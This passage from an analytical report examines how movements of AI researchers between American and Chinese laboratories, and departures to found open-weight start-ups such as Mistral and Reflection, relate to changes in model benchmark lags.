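Conference authors include many people who have never worked on a frontier model. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, studied a group closer to the frontier. Its June 2026 update covers 356 authors of DeepSeek's seven main papers. Hoover found affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

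The 53.5% is good evidence that a company can get close to the frontier with a team that largely trained at home. The 70.3% is almost no evidence of how often Chinese researchers return, because the study chose people by where they ended up working. Suppose 1,000 researchers go to the United States, 900 stay, and ten of the other 100 join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's papers would include only those ten. The Hoover Institution's conclusion that American institutions "train researchers who leave" may be true of these people, but the sample can't show that it is true in general.

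Almost 30% of the mobile authors did not end up in China, which is odd because they all worked on a Chinese company's papers. Some may have left the company, and the career histories recorded for others are probably wrong. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) took these histories from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that uses software to match papers to authors. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) found that OpenAlex has trouble telling apart researchers with the same name. One profile checked in that study listed three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belonged to three people.

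The DeepSeek data seem to have the same problem. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a maker of fuel cells. They also record eight years in the United States for Zhenda Xie, a member of DeepSeek's core team. But Allen, who looked up researchers' online biographies himself, reports in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (2025) that Xie was educated entirely in China.

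When OpenAlex merges two people's profiles, someone who never left China can appear to have worked abroad. The true share of DeepSeek authors with only Chinese affiliations is therefore probably higher than 53.5%. Merged profiles also combine several people's citations, which casts some doubt on the Hoover Institution's finding that the 80 authors with American affiliations are the most accomplished in the group.

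The author lists also include people who don't do research. In the DeepSeek-V3 report, 30 of the 197 authors worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance. Allen avoided this problem by looking only at core contributors and people who had left the company. He found where 22 of these 31 people had studied, and only two had foreign degrees, both doctorates. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the team behind DeepSeek-V2 included no one who had returned from abroad.

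### Signs that the flow is changing

Recruiters are now trying to bring experienced people back to China. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* describes Allen Sun, a Beijing headhunter who booked a trip to California as soon as Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff. He looks for Chinese-born employees at companies such as Google, Anthropic and Meta, and some of his clients let him match or exceed their American pay. His account shows demand for such people but not how many accept offers, and headhunters have an interest in making the market look busy.

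The number of AI researchers moving to the United States seems to have fallen sharply. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 89% fewer AI scholars moved there than in 2017, with an 80% drop in the past year alone. More scholars still arrived than left. If these figures are right, the annual number was about 55% of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the decline came in the past year, and another year of data could show a different trend. Worldwide, the consultancy BCG estimates that 12% fewer AI specialists moved between countries in 2025 than in 2024.

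The think tank Interface used online profiles to study a much broader group of 1.6 million AI professionals. Its *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) reports that the share of the American AI workforce with a Chinese degree fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between April 2024 and September 2025. Interface interprets similar declines in France and Singapore as a sign that people are going back to China.

That can explain only part of the decline. If the American AI workforce had stayed the same size, more than a quarter of its Chinese-trained members would have had to leave within 17 months. If none of them had left, the workforce would have had to grow by 38%. Departures, growth in other groups and changes in who keeps a public profile probably all contributed. Interface has too little data on China to check whether the missing people moved there.

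### Why researchers leave or stay

Pay is still mostly a reason to stay in the United States. According to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, pay packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times as large as those at big Chinese technology companies. According to Mint, hours are also usually better in the United States, and many Chinese professionals have families settled there.

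Access to chips also matters to the most sought-after people. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, Kelvin Sun, co-founder of a company that tracks AI talent, lists their main concerns as pay, compute and research freedom. "Cash gets people in the door; compute and impact are what keep them," he says. This should favour American companies, which have far more compute, unless a Chinese company offers a researcher a larger share of what it has. The AI scientist Zhu Song-Chun, who returned to China in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, told a friend that China had given him resources he could never have had in America, according to The Business Times.

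People who leave the United States often mention how they were treated there. Some told Mint that being Chinese made it harder to become a leader at work, and one engineer was afraid to travel because he might not be able to get back in. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. They also point out that China had few opportunities to work on leading AI models five or ten years ago, which is no longer the case. Other reasons, such as ageing parents or fear of gun violence, have little to do with AI.

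Survey results conflict on whether Chinese doctoral students and graduates plan to return home. Mint reports that four in five of the 6,700 Chinese citizens who earned American research doctorates in the year to June 2024 intended to stay. It also reports a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, in which 59% planned to go home in 2025, up from 38% in 2024. The LinkedIn survey includes students outside the United States, and neither survey shows what people did. Still, the one-year increase suggests that attitudes may have changed since the doctorate survey.

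Leaving China may be getting harder. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that Beijing restricts foreign travel by AI officials at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Europe, Singapore, South Korea, the Gulf and India

Europe is gaining AI workers from the United States but is not doing well with top researchers. Interface found that more AI professionals were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years. In the Carnegie Endowment data, Europe kept 60% of the NeurIPS authors who took their first degree there, a smaller share than China kept, and ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking of top institutions. Both results can hold because Interface also counts data specialists and even people in non-technical jobs who are interested in AI.

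South Korea kept 77% of its authors, second only to the United States at 89%. KAIST, a South Korean technical university, rose twelve places to third among the institutions that produce top AI researchers. Singapore's two main universities both entered the top 20.

Only about 10% of the 411 authors with Indian first degrees, or roughly 40 people, work in India. Many AI professionals in the Gulf come from India. In Interface's data, the Indian-trained share of the AI workforce in the United Arab Emirates rose from 28.2% to 33.4%. Most of these professionals could not build a frontier model, and none of these studies shows how many people with that ability the Gulf has attracted.

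### Whether departures matter if China trains its own researchers

The strongest argument for treating departures as secondary is that most of China's researchers trained in China. About 97% of the NeurIPS authors working in China took their first degree there, and on the rough estimate above, at least five in six of those have no foreign graduate degree. Allen found that even the professors who taught DeepSeek's researchers had mostly studied in China. If Chinese companies staff their laboratories this way, they would still have most of their researchers even if every departure from American laboratories were stopped.

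But these counts weight everyone equally, and returnees often have unusual influence. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of the ten researchers who moved to China, two founded companies (one was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI), two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, which covers science as a whole, reports that top performers have become about three percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones, and that returnees boost their local collaborators.

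Returnees may matter a lot even if they are few, though a senior job doesn't prove that someone brought decisive know-how. Engineers trained in China may also have had contact with American laboratories. Four of the 13 academic advisers whom Allen lists had worked for Microsoft's research arm, which lets people in China train without emigrating.

Comparing companies would be more informative than counting people. DeepSeek has very few returnees in its core team and Moonshot's founder has an American doctorate, yet their late-2025 models performed about equally well with similar training compute. This is only one pair of companies, and Moonshot had borrowed from DeepSeek's designs, but the comparison suggests that a Chinese laboratory can build a model of that quality without a returnee in charge.

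## What followed when researchers from American laboratories joined Chinese companies

Since early 2025, several Chinese companies have hired people from frontier laboratories, some of them to lead model development. Comparing a company's models before and after such a hire is one way to test whether capability spreads when people change employers.

| Researcher | Previous employer | New job | Arrival |
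|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind | Head of Seed, ByteDance's model research division | February 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Chief AI scientist at Tencent | December 2025 |
| Yonglong Tian | OpenAI | Head of multimodal models at Tencent | July 2026 |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Work on Alibaba's Qwen models | Unknown |

Wu was the most senior of the four. He joined Google in 2008 and worked on search ranking before moving to AI research, according to the Vietnamese news site VietTimes. He became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind in 2023 and helped develop its Gemini models. At ByteDance he took over Seed, helped reorganise it, and divided its resources between current models and long-term research.

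Yao earned his doctorate at Princeton, where he helped develop ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as web searches. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on its agents. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that he left OpenAI in September 2025 to join Tencent, while VietTimes reports that he joined Tencent in December. Both can be right if he started three months after leaving OpenAI. December is the better starting point for measuring his effect, but if he was already helping Tencent in the autumn, the intervals below are up to three months too short.

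Tian worked on computer vision at Google and joined OpenAI in October 2024. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) says he reports to Yao. Zhou's case is the least useful because the Indian broadcaster NDTV reports his move to Alibaba without a start date, which rules out a before-and-after comparison.

Yang Zhilin, who is often grouped with these researchers, took his doctorate in the United States and started his own company, Moonshot AI, in China in 2023. Because he founded Moonshot rather than joining it, the company can't be compared before and after his arrival.

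### ByteDance and Tencent

The two companies with the best-known hires have too few independent scores for anyone to follow their lag on a single index.

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), which covers the months just after Wu arrived, lists ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 alongside models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. ByteDance released Doubao Seed Code nine months after his arrival and Seed 2.0 after twelve. Artificial Analysis gave Doubao Seed Code no score because outside developers had no public way to connect to it, according to the firm's *Doubao Seed Codeの知能、性能、料金の分析*. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* reports that Seed 2.0 ranked sixth on the Text Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and third on a similar ranking for images.

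Sixth place in the world is a good result, but a rank doesn't measure how far a model trails the leaders, and it partly reflects which style of answer people like. There is also no comparable rank from before Wu arrived. He may have made a large difference at ByteDance, but the public figures are not enough to establish that.

Tencent's record is a little better. When Yao arrived, its model was Hunyuan 2.0, which had 406 billion parameters. Dataconomy's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters* (2025) covered the model in early December. It came out too early for him to have contributed much. The next model, Hy3-preview, followed on 23 April 2026, between four and five months after he joined. Tencent called it its most powerful yet, though it had only 295 billion parameters. But the company was still catching up with ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg story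 that SarkariForms reposted.

Hy3-preview scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)*. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same day, scored 60, and Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released three days earlier, scored 54, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), which copies Artificial Analysis's results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had scored 49 on the same version of the index. Hy3-preview was therefore at least 150 days behind, and probably more, since Opus 4.5 scored seven points higher.

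Later Tencent models are harder to rank. The finished version of Hy3 came out on 6 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Hy3*. Doubleword's *Hy3-FP8* lists its score as 25.3, but this is on a revised version of the index and can't be compared with the earlier score of 42. On 28 August Tencent released a preview of Hy4, with 770 billion parameters, according to TechNode.

The main evidence for that model comes from Tencent itself. *Hy4 Preview* describes a blind test in which 163 Tencent experts compared models on 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 51.2% of them and lost on 40.9%, which works out at 104 wins, 83 losses and 16 ties. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in seven. The margin over Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was smaller. The test therefore suggests that Tencent had caught up with Moonshot and Z.ai,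 but not that it had passed them.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, provides some independent support. Tencent's Hy4 preview passed on 1.6% of attempts, GLM 5.3 on 0.4% and Kimi K3 on none. These scores are too close to zero to rank the three models, but they give no sign that Tencent was still well behind the other Chinese developers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on 10.8%.

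If Hy4 preview did match Kimi K3, it did so 43 days after Moonshot announced that model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed leaders on Raschka's index, so Tencent's lag in late August would have been about 138 days. Tencent's April lag comes from a different index, so how much the lag changed is uncertain. Tencent's gain on other Chinese companies is clearer. It was 12 points behind Moonshot in April and roughly level by the end of August, less than nine months after Yao arrived. This is the best evidence that a hire from an American laboratory had a quick effect.

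It is too soon to judge Tian's work at Tencent. Hy4 preview can't process images, according to Channel Insider's *Tencent Hy4 Challenges Chinese AI Rivals With 770B Parameters*, so its performance isn't evidence about the work Tencent hired him to lead.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table uses Epoch AI's May 2026 data, in which some scores differ slightly from earlier ones. The lags are this report's calculation.

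| Company | Model | Release | ECI | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | 34 |
| DeepSeek | R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 162 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 229 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 140.6 | 207 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | 204 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 153 |
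| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 29 April 2025 | 139.7 | 133 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 100 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 16 February 2026 | 146.1 | 306 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 20 April 2026 | 150.2 | 195 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 133.1 | 205 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 62 |

Moonshot's first model in the table appeared more than two years after Yang founded the company, and it was almost seven months behind. That is slower than expected if Yang's American training was decisive. He was still at an American institution in 2019, but the methods behind today's reasoning models came years later, so he can't have brought them home. He may have brought something more general, such as research judgement and contacts.

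DeepSeek, whose staff mostly trained in China, came closest to the frontier of any Chinese company in the table. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 within 34 days of o1's full release, although Raschka's index puts R1 130 days behind, so the exact gap is uncertain. DeepSeek then fell back while Moonshot gained. Comparing the two companies in January 2025 would have suggested that returnees were unnecessary, but comparing them in April 2026 might have suggested the opposite. DeepSeek's last score in the data is also nearly five months older than Moonshot's, because DeepSeek's V4 model, released on 24 April 2026, had no ECI score yet.

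### Qwen after its technical lead left

If researchers take capability with them, the companies they leave should be worse off. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reports that Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer had told him of a plan to split the Qwen team into separate units for pretraining, post-training, text, images and speech. Lin announced his departure the next day. ChinaTechNews reports in *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) that he then founded an AI agent company, Pragmatik Labs, and that Qwen's head of post-training also left.

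Qwen's scores improved after Lin left. They had hardly moved between July 2025 and February 2026, while he was in charge, and the lag had grown from 100 days to 306. By 20 April it had fallen to 195 days. At the end of May, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to lmlearning.cn, three points above Kimi K2.6 and four below the leader. In August Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the new 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 "truly astonishing". It scored within a point of GLM-5.2, a model almost 28 times its size.

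The models released after Lin left don't show that his departure helped. The April models came out within weeks of it, so his team must have done most of the work on them while he was there, and he may deserve some credit for the later ones too. The team also kept its code, data and most of its staff. The evidence does suggest that a leading developer doesn't depend on one or two people from month to month. A loss of direction would take longer to show. Surge AI found that neither Alibaba's later Qwen 3.8 Max nor Kimi K3 passed any of its tax tasks.

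### A worked comparison: Meta

Meta hired heavily from rival laboratories in the summer of 2025. It is the only company discussed here that hired on a large scale and has ECI scores from both before and after, although its hires did not need to move to another country.

Comparing Meta only with its own past would be misleading, because other followers' positions were changing too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The solution is to subtract the change at companies that did not hire in the same way, following the method Moser and colleagues used for the émigré chemists.

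The comparison below is also this report's own calculation. "Before" is the lag at release of the best model each company had released by 15 July 2025. "After" is the lag at release of its best model that had a score by 30 April 2026.

| Company | Before (days) | After (days) | Change (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 205 | 62 | −143 |
| Alibaba | 133 | 195 | +62 |
| DeepSeek | 162 | 229 | +67 |
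| Moonshot | 207 | 153 | −54 |

The average change at the three comparison companies is

(62 + 67 − 54) / 3 = +25 days,

and so the estimate for Meta is

−143 − 25 = −168 days.

Meta gained about five and a half months on the others, but the gain took most of a year to show. Six months after the hiring, its highest-scoring model was still Llama 4 Maverick.

Meta's gain is 89 days against Moonshot alone and 210 against DeepSeek alone. Muse Spark's score is uncertain, and at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for it, Meta's lag would be 141 days and its gain on the others would fall to 89. Small differences in score between leading models can also change a lag noticeably. Alibaba's lag would have been 256 days instead of 195 if its last model had scored 0.2 points lower.

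Measuring the gap in points avoids some of this jumpiness. Meta was 11.9 points behind the best model when Maverick came out and 2.6 behind when Muse Spark came out. Over the same period, the gap at the other three companies grew by an average of 0.4 points, so Meta gained almost 10 points on them. Epoch AI found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, which makes this gain equal to about eight months of progress. Both methods show a large gain, and I think it is real.

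It is much less certain that the new researchers caused the recovery. Meta had been about level with the best closed model in mid-2024, and Maverick was an unusually poor release for the company. Companies tend to hire heavily after a failure, and some recovery is likely whatever they do. The comparison companies are also a poor match, because none of them had anything like Meta's supply of chips. Alibaba also recruited Zhou at an unknown date and lost Lin during the period.

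There are also too few cases, which is an even more basic problem. If hiring had no effect, one of the four companies would still have improved the most, and there would be a one in four chance that it was the one that hired. To bring that chance down to the usual standard of one in 20, Meta would have to improve more than 19 comparison companies. A Chinese recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen companies in the country can still sustain heavy investment in pretraining, which would be too few for such a test even with perfect data.

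### What else changed at the same time

More chips and money could be enough to explain Meta's recovery. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent $164.9 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, about 86% more than a year earlier. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan, about $9 billion, in the first quarter, up 18%.

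That makes money a weaker explanation for Tencent's progress, at least if its spending grew at a similar rate. Hy3-preview was also smaller than Hunyuan 2.0, so its improvement can't have come from more parameters. This fits Yao's view, reported by NDTV, that China's advantage may lie in small, efficient models. Tencent credits Hy4's improvement, however, to a much larger model, more data and better training methods, without separating their effects.

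The effects of reorganisation are harder to separate from those of hiring. Channel Insider says Tencent rebuilt its AI infrastructure in early 2026, and in July the company merged its language and multimodal teams under Yao. If these changes helped, he may deserve part of the credit, because a new leader from outside can often make changes that insiders can't. But a company could also reorganise without hiring anyone from OpenAI. Reorganising has drawbacks too. ChinaTechNews reports that after the merger Tencent lost its head of multimodal reinforcement learning, who had been there for less than nine months, and that the former head of its multimodal department was leaving.

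Tencent and ByteDance can copy published methods like anyone else. Covert distillation of American models is less likely to explain their progress than Moonshot's or Alibaba's, because Tencent and ByteDance were not among the companies that Anthropic and the American agencies accused. This is weak evidence, since the accusers may have missed some companies.

Tencent also hired many more people from ByteDance than from OpenAI, which may be a more important explanation than any of these.

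### Moves among Chinese companies

Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed division in the year to November 2026, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews, which draws on Chinese press reports. The Tencent hires went to work on infrastructure, data engineering and visual computing. They include the former head of Seed's visual AI platform and Feng Jiashi, who now leads a multimodal team at Tencent. A smaller group went to Alibaba to work on reinforcement learning and training infrastructure.

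Tacit knowledge should matter a great deal in these areas, so the 30 who joined Tencent may have brought more of it than Yao and Tian did. Tencent also started rebuilding its infrastructure in the same year. Without the date of each move, we can't tell how many of the 30 arrived early enough to help with Hy4.

The moves also suggest a way that know-how might spread after it reaches China. Wu brought experience from Google to Seed in early 2025. Engineers who then worked under him could have taken some of what they learned to Tencent about a year later, without having worked in the United States. I think this probably happened to some extent, but nobody has publicly traced a particular method along that route, and most of what these engineers know may come from ByteDance's own work.

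Some of the know-how started in China. Luo Fuli worked at Alibaba and then at DeepSeek, where she helped develop DeepSeek-V2. In November 2025 she joined Xiaomi to lead its MiMo models, according to VietTimes. Guo Daya left DeepSeek for ByteDance in April 2026 to run a team building AI agents, after Tencent and Alibaba had also approached him. The recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says core staff have rarely left DeepSeek or Moonshot. These two moves suggest DeepSeek's losses have mattered more than the recruiter's account implies, since both people took senior model development jobs at rivals.

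Pay gives companies another reason to expect departures. ChinaTechNews reports that specialists at Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot with three to five years of experience now routinely earn 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year or more. Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points* says ByteDance has denied a report that it offered a rival's researcher almost 100 million yuan a year. ByteDance said its share options vest over four years, which gives staff some reason to stay.

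Many of the people who leave large Chinese companies don't join or start another frontier developer, so their departures spread the ability to use AI more than the ability to build a leading model. ChinaTechNews counts more than 100 senior departures in a year, but the founders among them have mostly avoided general-purpose models, and a Baidu vice president went to a heavy machinery maker. Wang Yunhe, who led Huawei's Pangu models, started an agent company because he thought the large-model contest was nearly over, according to OhmyNews.

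## What followed when researchers left closed laboratories to build open-weight models

Researchers can spread AI capability to other countries without moving abroad. In 2023 Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral AI in Paris, where all three already worked. A count of researchers who moved between countries would not include them, yet anyone in the world could download their first model, Mistral 7B, on the day they released it.

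Sakana AI, which the former Google researchers David Ha and Llion Jones helped found in Tokyo, benefited from open-weight models. In March 2024 it released a Japanese-language model that was good at mathematics, made by merging the parameters of three models that other developers had built from Mistral 7B. One of the three had been trained in Japanese and two in mathematics. Work done in Paris had reached Tokyo within six months without anyone needing to move. But Sakana did not learn how to pretrain such a model, because a weight release leaves out the data and much of the training method.

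### The reasons they give

Reflection AI, an American company, gives the fullest explanation. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded it in 2024. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025), the company argues that AI advanced this far because researchers published ideas such as self-attention and next-token prediction. It warns that a handful of closed laboratories could come to control the money, compute and talent needed to build AI. It also argues that outsiders can find risks in open models that closed development would hide.

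In Constantin's *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (2026), Laskin also says, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." He presumably means that customers of a closed service only rent it.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has emphasized open science more. When she announced plans for the first product from her company, Thinking Machines Lab, she promised a significant open-source component, and the company said it would publish technical papers and best practices, according to VentureBeat. But she hasn't committed to publishing everything. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that she was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and suggests that she may again decide case by case.

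These statements are also advertisements. Reflection published its statement with the news that it had raised $2 billion, and ended it by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* mentions several organisations that couldn't use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons, which makes them potential customers for an American or French open-weight model.

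Many researchers who leave AI labs go on to build closed models themselves, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, so distrust of closed development can't be the general reason people leave. The reasons founders give are better evidence of why some of them chose open weights than of why they resigned.

### Mistral's fast start

Mistral was founded on 28 April 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Mistral AI*, and raised about €105 million that June. It released Mistral 7B five months after its founding and the larger Mixtral 8x7B less than three months after that. The table uses the October 2025 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and measures lag against closed models.

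| Model | Release | Weights | ECI | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | Open | 111.5 | at least 197 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | Open | 118.0 | at least 272 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | Open, non-commercial | 127.4 | at least 106 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | Closed | 134.2 | 237 |

The first three lags are minimums because some earlier OpenAI models have no score. If the first version of GPT-4 Turbo was as good as the April 2024 version, for example, Mistral Large 2 was 261 days behind instead of 106.

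Mixtral was well behind GPT-4 but about level with the best open-weight models of its day, and it was efficient to train. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 0.77 trillion trillion operations, slightly less than Meta's Llama 2-70B, which scored 1.6 points lower. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took about five times as much compute as Mixtral and scored 4.4 points lower.

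Lample and Lacroix had helped to build Meta's first Llama models, and within months they were making better use of compute at Mistral than Meta or Abu Dhabi. This is some of the best evidence that researchers take capability with them when they move. It isn't conclusive, because Meta had published a paper on Llama that anyone could read, and Mixtral came out five months after Llama 2. Meta also kept making progress, releasing Llama 2 after what Cloutier and colleagues call an "exodus" from its research laboratory to Mistral.

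### How Mistral fell behind

Mistral lost ground to DeepSeek in 2024, and a shortage of chips doesn't seem to have been the cause. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 21 trillion trillion operations, as much as GPT-4. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored almost 5 points higher with about a sixth of the computation. Mistral's team had been unusually efficient in 2023, but it was now much less efficient than a Chinese team whose members had hardly any training abroad.

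Mistral was also late to reasoning models. It released its first, Magistral, in June 2025, nine months after OpenAI's o1-preview and almost five months after DeepSeek-R1. What its founders learned at Meta and DeepMind before 2023 would have been of limited help, because reasoning models became important only after they left.

In December 2025 Mistral briefly caught up by one measure. Mistral Large 3 scored 1,418 on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, against 1,423 for DeepSeek V3.2, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* notes that DeepSeek had released V3.2 the day before Mistral Large 3 came out.

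The gap is wide again. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. In November the model scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. By then a shortage of compute was a more plausible explanation for the gap. Mistral AI says it trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, whereas Reflection used 10,500 newer chips for reinforcement learning alone. Mistral now has more money to spend, having raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

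### Thinking Machines and Reflection

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. Five months later the company had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to OhmyNews, without having released a product. Its first product, Tinker, is a paid service that lets customers further train other developers' open-weight models.

The company released the first model of its own, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, with 975 billion parameters. Willison quotes its admission that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company presented Inkling as a good base for customers to adapt using Tinker. Its later model, Inkling 2 Small, did much better, scoring 31 on the Artificial Analysis index in November. That was one point below Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and two below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and made it the best open-weight model from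 outside China.

Reflection began with coding tools. Its first agent, Asimov, ran on other companies' models. In October 2025, the company turned to building its own open-weight models. It had hired people who had worked on Google's PaLM and Gemini and on ChatGPT. It has raised about $4.7 billion and signed contracts for more than $7 billion of compute, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表* (2026).

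Reflection had hoped to release a model in early 2026 but published the weights of Beam, its first, on 16 October. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that much of the compute Reflection had arranged became available only in June. Once it had the chips, it used them heavily. Four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips comes to

10,500 × 24 × 28 ≈ 7 million chip-hours.

Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during its run. Its scores were still rising when the run ended, according to the Help Net Security article *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026).

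Reflection says Beam is competitive with GLM-5.2, and two coding tests support this. Beam scored 80.1 to GLM-5.2's 81.0 on one and 44.4 to 44.0 on the other. If Beam was level with GLM-5.2, then on release it was 225 days behind closed models by the Artificial Analysis index, or 332 days by the ECI. There is no comparable figure for Inkling.

Beam is meant to compete on cost as well. Reflection estimates the compute needed to answer a question as

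2 × active parameters × tokens generated,

and says that on hard reasoning tests Beam needs only a third to a quarter of what GLM-5.2 needs. Beam uses 23 billion parameters for each token and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion, which accounts for a factor of 1.7. The rest must come from writing about half as many tokens. Reflection achieved this by penalising unnecessary length in training. Antonoglou told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a team which applies such a penalty naively gets a model that learns not to solve the task at all.

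### From founding to a competitive model

A model counts as competitive here if it performed about as well as open-weight models from established developers, even if one of those models was clearly better.

| Company | Founded | First open-weight model | First competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, after 5 months | Mixtral 8x7B, after 7 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Inkling, after 17 months | Inkling 2 Small, after 21 months at most |
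| Reflection | Spring 2024 | Beam, after about 30 months | None by November 2026 |

Mistral had a much easier target. A common rule of thumb for pretraining compute is

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations by this rule, four times as many as Mixtral. Reinforcement learning, a stage that hardly existed in that form in 2023, also required nearly a million practice environments.

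The founding dates also exaggerate the difference, because the two American companies sold other products first. Reflection released Beam a year after it announced its change of direction. Even so, an experienced team can no longer expect to produce a competitive model within months. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs in Paris, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, Europe's largest seed round. Mistral operated on about a tenth of that in its first months.

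### Why the best open-weight models are Chinese

In July 2024, the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was 71 days behind the leading closed models at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary of Raschka's data. Understanding AI found that by the end of 2025, no American or French open-weight model was as good as the top Chinese ones.

The most important reason is probably company policy. The American companies with the best models don't release their weights, so a ranking of open-weight models leaves out most of America's strongest teams. It compares China's best developers with American start-ups and with large American companies that release their second-best models. If Anthropic released the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the best open-weight model would be American.

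It remains unclear why American start-ups full of people from frontier laboratories trail Moonshot and DeepSeek. Model size does not explain the gap in Reflection's case. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is only about a tenth larger than Reflection's Beam and uses fewer parameters for each token, but it scored 33 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, against Beam's 18. K2 Horizon, the university model from Abu Dhabi, matched Beam's score with a quarter fewer parameters. So far, Reflection's results show no advantage from its team's experience at Google and OpenAI.

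Money doesn't explain much either. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) reports that Moonshot had raised about $2 billion, less than half of Reflection's total. Blaze Media also reported a DeepSeek round of more than $7 billion, and FutureSearch later reported one of about $16 billion, but DeepSeek overtook Mistral long before either round.

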